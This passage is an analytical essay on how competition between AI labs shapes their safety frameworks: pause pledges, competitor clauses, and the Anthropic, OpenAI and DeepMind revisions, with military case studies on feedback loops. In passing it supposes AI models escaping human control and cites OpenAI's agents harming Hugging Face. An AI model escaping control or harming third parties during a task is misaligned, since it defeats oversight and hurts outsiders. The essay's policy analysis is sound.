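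In Gan's model, one more month of delay at racing speed would lower the total hazard by 0.083. A lab might refuse that month because it is impatient or because it bears only a third of the hazard it creates, but together these reasons would justify giving up a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the prize. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two reasons don't explain, and its share is not quite an independent finding. Gan's other estimates also depend on the inputs. On average, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit, but only 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent.

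Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one lab's credible commitment to caution can lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. In a petition for an international way to slow development, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios).

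These models make the dilemma precise, but it depends on assumptions the modelers chose. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths, within five years if nobody took further precautions. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, they put the chance at 10 percent or less. So they seem to think the problem is serious but fairly tractable. These opinions don't show how anyone behaves in a race.

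### An experiment with paid players

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* how people behave in a simple version of an AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player chose. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

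A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players in both groups chose it 56 percent of the time. In a group added later with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose it 64 percent of the time, so the level of risk had some effect, but surprisingly little. The researchers also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, and it did not.

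The rival's last move seemed to matter more. After a rival's unsafe move, a player's log-odds of choosing Unsafe rose by 0.86, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In fuller models, which let the effects depend on one another, the increase was 0.61 to 0.64, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. But in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the increase was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

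The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of unsafe play by 0.30, so players who were behind took more risk. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only in the model that also accounted for the player's first move. Without the first move, it was 0.24 and not significant. In a simpler model, players who were ahead took slightly more risk, if anything. All these results are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after seeing that their predictions had failed.

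The experiment shows little directly about companies. The participants were individuals with two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt rivals and the public. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. Players also saw each other's safety choices after every round. A developer sees when a rival releases a model, but usually not which tests the rival skipped.

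Still, the experiment is evidence that people can respond more to a rival's conduct than to the size of their own risk, and companies sometimes plan to do the same. OpenAI, for example, has allowed itself to loosen its safeguards in response to a competitor, though it did not have to decide within two minutes as the players did. The experiment also suggests a way to reduce unsafe choices, because players who copy unsafe moves may also copy safe ones. In the researchers' simulation of the game, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90 percent was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

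### The case that pressure teaches

Military scholars often see pressure as a reason for improvement. In his 2010 article on the British in Helmand, Farrell wrote that war "disciplines militaries", because they must refine their methods or risk defeat. His *Unbeatable* (2018), based on interviews with members of the Afghan Taliban, gives an example. In 2006 and 2007 the Taliban tried to overrun British outposts in Helmand with fairly conventional infantry assaults. British defense intelligence estimated the Taliban dead in the thousands. Taliban field commanders then turned to ambushes and roadside bombs, and three interviewees confirmed that the purpose was to reduce Taliban casualties.

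Even so, the Taliban were slow to change. In October 2008 some 300 fighters attacked the provincial capital, Lashkar Gah, and air power killed about half of them. The Taliban's military commission in Quetta did not order its units to avoid direct combat until 2010. Farrell describes a "competency trap", in which armed forces have invested so much in one way of fighting that they find it hard to abandon. If thousands of deaths took years to change a general rule, an AI developer can hardly count on a few embarrassing incidents to change its own rules.

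Organizations also learn little from defeat if their leaders have other priorities. *Unbeatable* cites Harkness and Hunzeker's study of the British campaign in Southern Cameroons in 1960–61, in which politicians put wider political interests ahead of military effectiveness and so undermined what the troops had learned. An AI company whose leaders care mostly about market share could likewise undermine what its safety team has learned.

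The commercial argument is that competition could improve safety because customers want AI they can rely on. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that deletes them or ignores its permissions, so a developer could win customers by making its agent better behaved. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, by the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that business buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security. But in Futurum's own survey of 820 decision-makers, the leading measures of success were productivity (55 percent) and cost reduction (51 percent), so demand for reliability may be too weak to support the argument.

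Customers may also pay for fewer safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, instead advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

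This doesn't prove that Anthropic made its models less safe. A more accurate filter can interrupt fewer innocent users while stopping just as many dangerous ones. But ordinary users notice only the interruptions, so they can't tell a better filter from a looser one and would be happy with either.

Competition probably improves safety practices whose failure hurts the customer, such as keeping an agent within its permissions. It probably weakens some that protect outsiders, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because those tests take time and the safeguards that follow from them annoy paying users. This is an inference from the incentives, and nobody seems to have measured it.

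### Why a rival lab is unlike an enemy

If nothing goes wrong, a developer that skimps on safety testing gets to market sooner and can conclude that the tests it skipped were unnecessary. An enemy would attack weaknesses in an army's doctrine, but a rival lab has no such reason to expose a developer's poor testing and may feel pressure to match the time saved.

A disaster might not correct this, because it could hurt careful and careless developers alike. This is the main difference from war, where one side's loss is the other's gain. In the two-lab example, both labs lose 150, so the careful lab gains no advantage from having been careful.

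Suppose the total damage to the labs stays at 300 but all of it falls on the lab that caused the disaster. A lab that cuts then gains 25 and loses 30 (10 percent of 300), so neither lab cuts.

Courts can move the cost in this way if they can establish which company caused the harm. They can also make that company pay for damage to the public, which the labs otherwise leave out of their calculations. But a court can't collect more than a company has. If the lab in the example could pay at most 200, the expected cost of cutting would fall to 20, and cutting would be profitable again. Liability should therefore work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Lawsuits also normally follow the harm, so the race may be over before a court rules.

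Customers can act faster, but only on what they notice and care about. They are most useful when a failure disrupts their own work and they can easily switch to another developer. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, but a company doesn't have to be a developer's customer to be harmed this way, and one that isn't a customer can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription.

Regulators can fine labs for cutting before anything goes wrong. In the original example, a lab gains 10 by cutting. If an inspector catches half of the labs that cut and fines each of them 30, the expected fine is 15, which is more than the gain. But the fine has to apply to both labs. If it applies to only one, that lab stays careful and expects 10, while its rival cuts and expects 60. A national regulator has this problem with foreign developers it cannot fine.

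Some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, perhaps because they need a rule that applies to every firm. Their request can be both sincere and self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

A voluntary agreement does less. In late September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to adopt safety controls and undergo audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and expects it not to slow the race. The audits could still make the race somewhat safer by getting developers to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, though, raising the share of every lab's computing power that goes to safety research from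 5 to 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent. And without penalties, a bad audit harms a developer only to the extent that its customers and investors hear about it and react.

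## Telling an improved safety rule from a weakened one

When a developer drops a safety rule, it can describe the change as learning while critics describe it as retreat. Both can be partly right, because one rewrite can improve some parts of a framework and weaken others. A change is a revision if it follows evidence that the old rule served its purpose poorly, and erosion if it lowers protection without evidence that the protection was unnecessary.

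Strictness is a poor way to tell an improved safety rule from a weakened one. In the First World War, a very strict German rule required troops to hold the foremost trench, and replacing it with an elastic defense was an improvement.

Five questions work better, though they are rules of thumb and can give conflicting answers:

1. What evidence prompted the change? Test results, incidents and failures of the old rule count for a lot. A prediction that the rule will become hard to follow counts for less.
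2. Does the new rule still cover the same hazard? A developer can weaken its safeguards without touching them, by raising the level of danger at which they start to apply.
3. What replaces the protection that the developer dropped? A duty to write a report about a dangerous model is a poor substitute for a duty to hold it back.
4. Would the developer have made the change if it had no rivals?
5. Who agreed with the change, apart from the people who decided on it?

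The questions about coverage and replacement matter most because they concern the protection itself. Those about rivals and outside agreement mainly help readers judge whether to trust the developer's reasons, which matters less because a company can make a good change for selfish reasons.

The German high command had plenty of evidence, was still guarding against a breakthrough, and replaced the rigid line with defense in depth and counterattacks. There was less agreement, since experienced officers such as Lossberg objected. The question about rivals doesn't apply to a war, because the enemy is the hazard. A safety framework protects people from a developer's own models, so a developer that relaxes a rule because of a rival needs an additional argument for doing so.

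A change at Anthropic shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a safety rule has been improved or weakened. The company's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that the extra days had made the tests better and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones. The change improved the rule if later tests were more thorough, but weakened it if they were only less frequent.

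### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In the September 2023 first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group in London). Anthropic later described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only once stricter safeguards were in place.

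Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving an AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors are close and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

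This leaves out a close race against at least one careless rival, which is when a developer would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.
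- Governments had moved slowly on safety and turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models. The think tank RAND has described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers and judged it "currently not possible".

Only the ambiguity of the tests is evidence that the old rule was working badly, and it is a better reason to improve the tests than to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic's experience with the old rule was fairly good. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It reports that the policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that it introduced them alone and at reasonable cost. The case for the rewrite rests mostly on a forecast about levels of danger that its models had not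 yet reached.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still makes firm promises about the most familiar hazard, but its promises get weaker as the danger gets worse. For help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, whatever its rivals do. For new kinds of these weapons, which could cause far more damage, it promises to apply protections at least that strong to more uses of its models. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard for these new weapons, probably including much stronger security against theft. For AI that could automate AI research itself, Anthropic promises security projects, close monitoring of its own development work and public reports, but adds that it can't "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

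Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive. The approval requirement is a real check, and the reports should tell outsiders more than the old policy did, but neither obliges the company to stop.

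Anthropic answers the question about rivals in the policy's introduction, where it attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's board consults the trust before approving changes to the policy but doesn't need its consent. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, calls Anthropic the most striking example of a lab giving in to its incentives, because it had talked the most about safety. He also blames the companies for the race, arguing that they stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

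Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the old promise was unbreakable, but it answers Tegmark less well, because a company still gives something up when it withdraws a promise it could have broken. Before February 2026, Anthropic would have had to explain why it was not pausing.

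On balance, the new reporting improves Anthropic's safety rules, but the change to the pause commitment weakens them. Anthropic showed that pausing alone might be costly and achieve little, but it did not show that the protection was unnecessary.

The company has since tightened some of the policy. Version 3.2, from April 2026, let the trust request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1, from earlier that month, clarified that the company could pause even when the policy didn't require it. That may have reassured some readers, but it didn't commit the company to pausing.

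Other changes are harder to classify, such as those to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July 2026, in version 3.4, the damage only had to be comparable to COVID-19, which brings more weapons under the rule. But the model now had to be able to replace a kind of expert of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred, which sounds like a higher bar than "significantly help". Without knowing how Anthropic tests for each, an outsider can't tell whether the safeguards would now start sooner or later.

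### The argument for competitor clauses

The reasoning behind Anthropic's rewrite was not new. It had already served to justify competitor clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. Of thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six compared their risks with those of competitors' models, openly or by implication, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, found. Three of the clauses differ a good deal:

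| Framework | When the developer may relax its safeguards | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
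| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model can do little that public models with weaker security can't | Applies to security levels |

Put as a chain of premises, the argument for such clauses runs like this:

1. A rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so the danger already exists.
2. A company that lowers its own safeguards to near the rival's level therefore adds little to it.
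3. A company that keeps its safeguards high loses time, money and users, and with them its influence over how the technology develops.
4. So lowering the safeguards does little harm, and may do some good.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both argued that matching a rival adds little risk. According to Williams and colleagues, no framework at the time openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for doing so. Four months later, Anthropic came close when it wrote that if it alone stopped, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research".

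The premise that a rival has already created the danger is hard to check. A company has to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, but rivals keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. A company may not even know these things about its own model. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that overestimates a rival's model, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will relax its own rules by mistake. Both errors give a company under pressure a reason to do what it already wants to do, so they are probably more common than the opposite errors.

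The claim that matching adds little risk is most plausible for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who can use the rival's model may gain nothing from a second one. Williams and colleagues argue that even then, the claim holds only if the terrorist knows that the rival's model is the dangerous one and can easily switch to it, and if the two models together are no more useful than either alone. A malicious user might try the best-known model first.

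A rival's release of a model without a safeguard against accidents does not excuse dropping the same safeguard, because harm from accidents grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose that a model without the safeguard gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. A small rival with 10 million conversations a day causes 10 such cases a day. If a company with 200 million conversations a day then drops the safeguard, it adds 200 more. A second unsafe model also adds risk when models could escape human control. If each of two unsafe models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 percent, nearly double the chance for one model. Several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

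Losing influence is a more serious worry, but it isn't certain. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can prepare a company for later regulation. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in early 2026, days after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A few days of downloads are weak evidence about the race as a whole. The worry also rests on the assumption that a company that keeps its influence will use it for safety, which seems doubtful if the company has just lowered its safeguards to keep up.

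Standards can fall even if every judgment is correct. One careless developer can set off a rapid decline as the others match it, or standards can decline in steps too small for anyone to object to. If five companies each make three changes, and each change raises the total risk by 2 percent, the risk rises by about 35 percent (1.02^15 ≈ 1.35). Each company could truthfully say that its own changes were minor. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, because the rival can lower its safeguards again and OpenAI could then lower its own without breaking the promise.

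Anthropic's policy has changed in steps like these. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, it withdrew the general promise. Anthropic had an argument for each step, but it would have been hard to defend going from the 2023 policy to the 2026 policy in a single change.

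Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn that if a company is sued after weakening a safeguard, it can't easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because it had introduced the safeguard against that danger. Their brief argues that these problems could arise, but it doesn't study clauses in use, so it can't show how often they do.

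The argument for matching is strongest for security against theft. If anyone can download a model for free, a thief gains little by stealing an equally capable one. The company can also test the free model directly instead of guessing what it can do. A clause limited to this case would do little harm, but the same argument doesn't justify clauses that also cover accidents or loss of control.

A clause about competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to match its close competitors' safeguards if all of them have strong ones. The weakness is that a single careless or secretive lab among them cancels this obligation. Anthropic also promises a serious effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if this costs no more than it cost the rival, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

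Public calls for a pause in 2026 had the same problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. But none of them offered to pause before the others, and the pause would start only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms they could verify.

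### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025, and the change counts as erosion by most of the five tests. OpenAI justified the clause by what a rival might do, not by a test or incident showing that its own safeguards were excessive, and the clause would have no purpose without rivals. Its conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old clause, which Anthropic could have used before a rival had built a dangerous model. OpenAI also has to announce any use of the clause, which would at least give outsiders a chance to object.

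The rest of the 2025 framework is stricter. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes another improvement, Safeguards Reports, which explain how protections work and how the company checks them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads these reports and recommends whether to deploy. A committee of the board oversees the decisions of OpenAI's leaders, but the leaders can reject the group's recommendation, so a good report doesn't prevent a bad decision, although it makes one more embarrassing.

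OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is mostly a different kind of change, because it makes part of the company's safety work a matter for regulators, who are outsiders with some power to object. But OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from this legal document. The new framework is an improvement only to the extent that it makes existing promises harder to withdraw.

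The August 2026 changes do much better on the tests. The Hugging Face break-in provided clear evidence for them, the wider monitoring covered more of the hazard without dropping anything, and competition was a reason not to act. Outside agreement is the weak point, since the public account is mostly OpenAI's own. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which would not have happened if it had only relabeled its old practices.

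The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, didn't mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In September 2025 it removed that sentence, which had made almost the whole framework conditional. It kept a narrower provision on security levels and a general remark that some safeguards do society much less good unless all relevant companies adopt them. The removal only partly undid the February change, and Williams and colleagues still count the framework among those that measure risk against competitors.

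DeepMind has also widened its framework. The Future of Life Institute credits it with adding manipulation of people by AI, models that pursue the wrong goals, and risks from models used inside the company. But the institute also found that DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause, and that outsiders couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Adding risks to the framework is an improvement if it leads to more testing, but it can't make up for the lost commitments to pause, because a test is of little use if nobody has to act on a bad result.

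### The July 2026 review

The July 2026 AI Safety Index is the institute's own assessment of nine companies. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. They also sent the companies 35 questions, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator and could explain their grades in writing. The institute averaged the grades.

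Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks. The review found that four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. The fifth was xAI, whose thresholds the reviewers considered "effectively non-binding". One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best framework grade, a B-, ahead of OpenAI's C+ and DeepMind's C. The two verdicts are compatible because the grade covers the whole framework, and Anthropic's is unusually detailed.

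The four-out-of-five figure counts companies rather than commitments, and it groups rather different changes together. Anthropic withdrew a general promise to hold back unsafe models, while OpenAI kept its rule against deploying such models but added an exception. Both changes weaken protection, but a reader who sees only the figure could easily think they are equally large.

The institute is not neutral either. Its chair, Tegmark, said on the day of publication that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The indicators include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Neither indicator affects the grades for safety frameworks, however, and the finding about pause pledges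 fits the companies' own documents, at least for Anthropic.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven reviewers, went further, saying on the Future of Life Institute's summary page that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's position. Anthropic has declined to promise that it will always hold such a system back, which is different from planning to release it, although the difference could become small in a close race.

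The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on documents may lead it to undervalue things like safety culture. Its evidence ends two months before OpenAI expanded its monitoring. A panel that met in September might have rated OpenAI's practice more highly, but would have had the same reason to object to the competitor clause unless OpenAI had removed it.

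## Feedback: how an organization finds out that its rules are failing

Before a developer can use evidence to revise a safety rule, someone has to notice that the rule is failing. According to Hunzeker and Harkness, most researchers who study wartime adaptation skip this step because they assume that armies know when their methods don't work. Front-line soldiers are the first to see an attack fail, but they often can't tell whether the tactic was bad or something else went wrong. They have little time, they see only a small part of a confusing battle, and armies train them to fight rather than to analyze.

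Collecting more reports doesn't solve this. By the end of the First World War, British headquarters in France was handling 195,000 telegrams a month, and one American effort to measure progress in Vietnam produced 90,000 pages of data a month. A commander who receives everything can't pick out the few reports that matter. Hunzeker told Filipoff that American forces did not learn quickly in Iraq or Afghanistan either, and repeated a veteran's remark that their system for lessons learned was really one for "lessons collected and disseminated".

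Hunzeker and Harkness think an army needs a feedback loop, a standing arrangement that carries filtered evidence of failure to people able to change the rules. Napoleon had a simple version, a small group of officers whom he sent to find and interpret whatever he needed to know. A modern army would use a unit of analysts, and Hunzeker and Harkness describe what makes such a unit work:

- It includes specialists who know the enemy, the type of war and the place. In practice, armies often give intelligence staff chores such as laminating maps.
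- Front-line soldiers take part in the analysis, ideally in rotation. Debriefing them is not enough, because tired troops tend to see it as a distraction.
- Its members can criticize a popular or high-ranking commander without being punished or passed over for promotion.
- Its findings go directly to a commander with authority over the units that are fighting. In a counterinsurgency this may be the head of a battalion, and in a large conventional war it may be the commander of the whole theater.

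The first three conditions are there because analysts who filter reports can discard the wrong ones, or keep the ones that fit what they already expected.

### The British Army before and after 1917

From mid-1915, British infantry on the Western Front attacked in successive lines behind a heavy bombardment. The lines were easy targets for any machine guns that survived the shelling, and the men, who mostly carried rifles, could do little once they lost artillery support. At Loos in the autumn of 1915, the British lost 43,000 men, nearly four times the German losses, and gained almost no ground. On the first day of the Somme, they suffered nearly 58,000 casualties. Headquarters concluded mainly that it should plan more meticulously. Some divisions tried looser formations, but headquarters does not seem to have seriously considered that the standard tactics were at fault.

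Hunzeker and Harkness attribute this partly to the lack of a feedback loop. In August 1914 the British General Staff had fewer than 450 officers, while the German army had 3,000 staff officers. The British force in France then grew from six divisions to 70 by the end of 1916, which took up most of the staff's attention. Every division and corps had its own reporting forms, and divisions kept moving (12 of them passed through a single corps in 1916). Headquarters stopped rotating its senior staff officers through the front lines because it feared that too many would die. From October 1914 the War Office in London published the pamphlets *Notes from the Front*, but these passed on whatever seemed to have worked, with little analysis. Headquarters in France had no formal part in them.

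In February 1917, headquarters created Training Branch, a permanent office for training and doctrine. It brought staff officers and combat commanders together in working groups so that new manuals would reflect what was happening at the front. By May, headquarters was circulating accounts of experiments in four of its armies. It also told every unit to organize its infantry into platoons with a mix of weapons, including light machine guns and rifle grenades. By 1918, British infantry tactics were far more flexible than before, although historians disagree about whether they had caught up with German tactics.

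The dates slightly weaken the theory. Headquarters issued its instructions on platoons in the same month it created Training Branch, so the new office can't have spent long gathering the evidence for them. Headquarters may have decided to change its tactics first and then set up the office to carry out the decision. Hunzeker and Harkness claim that the branch played an important part but concede that it doesn't deserve all the credit.

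### A battalion in the Southern Cameroons

The other case is much smaller. In August 1960 Britain sent one battalion to the Southern Cameroons, a territory it administered in West Africa, where an insurgency had spread from neighboring French Cameroon. The battalion's intelligence team included three police officers who specialized in subversion and terrorism, a French liaison officer and a few Cameroonian soldiers. The team often visited the front-line companies and sent a short report to them and to the War Office every two weeks. Officers evidently read these reports, because almost every surviving copy has replies or comments attached.

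The team discovered failures that the troops could not have seen. One company raided an insurgent camp near the border and at first considered the raid a success. Then British officers attached to French units reported that the same insurgents had turned up on the French side. The battalion also realized that it was translating documents and interrogations too slowly for the information to be useful, and that it could hardly surprise anyone under rules that forbade its soldiers to fire first. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Robinson, complained in an official report that the government had sent troops without giving them a mission.

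The government did little about any of this. Three interrogators joined the team in April 1961, about three months after the battalion began asking for more staff, but the battalion later criticized the War Office for acting slowly and late. Instead of following the battalion's recommendations, the government withdrew after 15 months. By then there were at least 1,000 insurgents in the territory. The battalion commander could change how his men patrolled, but only the government in London could send more translators or change the law. A feedback loop in an AI company could fail in the same way if a testing team accurately reports a problem to the head of testing, but fixing it would require a delay that only the chief executive can approve.

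Hunzeker and Harkness built their theory from the documents of this campaign, so the campaign illustrates the theory but can't test it. The Western Front is the real test, because the same army fought the same enemy there with and without a good feedback loop. But when the loop changed in 1917, the British also had many more guns and shells, and some historians think the earlier shortage was the main obstacle. Hunzeker and Harkness reply that the French started the war with far better supplies and got stuck too. This is a good argument that shells were not enough, but it doesn't show that feedback was what was missing.

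Both cases are also British. In both, the army eventually recognized its failures, so they don't show how often an army with a good feedback loop still misses a failure. A permanent office may not always be necessary, since the German army learned a great deal in 1916 from Kuhl's interviews with front-line officers.

### The Butt Report

Front-line reports can also be sincere but wrong. In 1941, British bomber crews attacked Germany at night, navigating largely by estimating their position from speed, heading and time. When they returned, the only evidence of where their bombs had fallen was their own accounts. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, the early debriefings seemed encouraging.

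By then some bombers carried cameras. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, arranged for David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to compare the photographs with what the crews claimed. Butt studied 633 photographs from night raids in June and July 1941, along with summaries of the operations, and finished in August. He counted an attack as successful if the aircraft came within five miles of its target. This was a generous standard, because a circle with that radius covers more than 75 square miles, and in many places most of it would be open country.

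| Aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Under a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| With no moon | 1 in 15 |

These figures leave out the crews that set off but did not claim to have attacked. Including them lowers the overall share by another third, to about 22 percent.

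Butt admitted that the evidence had flaws, but he was confident of the general picture. Nearly half of the photographs were not taken at the moment of the attack, and he could compare those only with the navigator's estimate of the aircraft's position. A banking aircraft could also point its camera at the wrong place.

Bomber Command's chief, Sir Richard Peirse, didn't think his aircraft could have caused the damage "known to have been achieved" if so few had found their targets. But according to the Royal Air Force's history of its operational research, reconnaissance photographs had shown that some oil plants Bomber Command claimed to have knocked out were undamaged and working. Another senior officer, Robert Saundby, pointed out that the weather had been unusually bad and that the photographs taken from the bombers covered only a tenth of the flights. He also suggested that squadron commanders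 gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later thought the commanders had given the cameras to their best crews.

The objection about the weather was reasonable, but the one about sample size was weak. The photographs came from more than 500 flights, and if those flights were typical, chance alone would shift a result of one in three by only about four percentage points either way. A biased choice of crews would matter more, but Saundby and Harris contradicted each other about the direction of the bias.

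The objections made little difference, because the report had gone to Bomber Command's superiors. Cherwell told Churchill that the figures were striking even if they were inaccurate. Churchill called it "a very serious paper" and asked Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, for proposals. Portal also suspected the numbers were inaccurate, but he agreed that navigation was perhaps the bombers' greatest operational problem.

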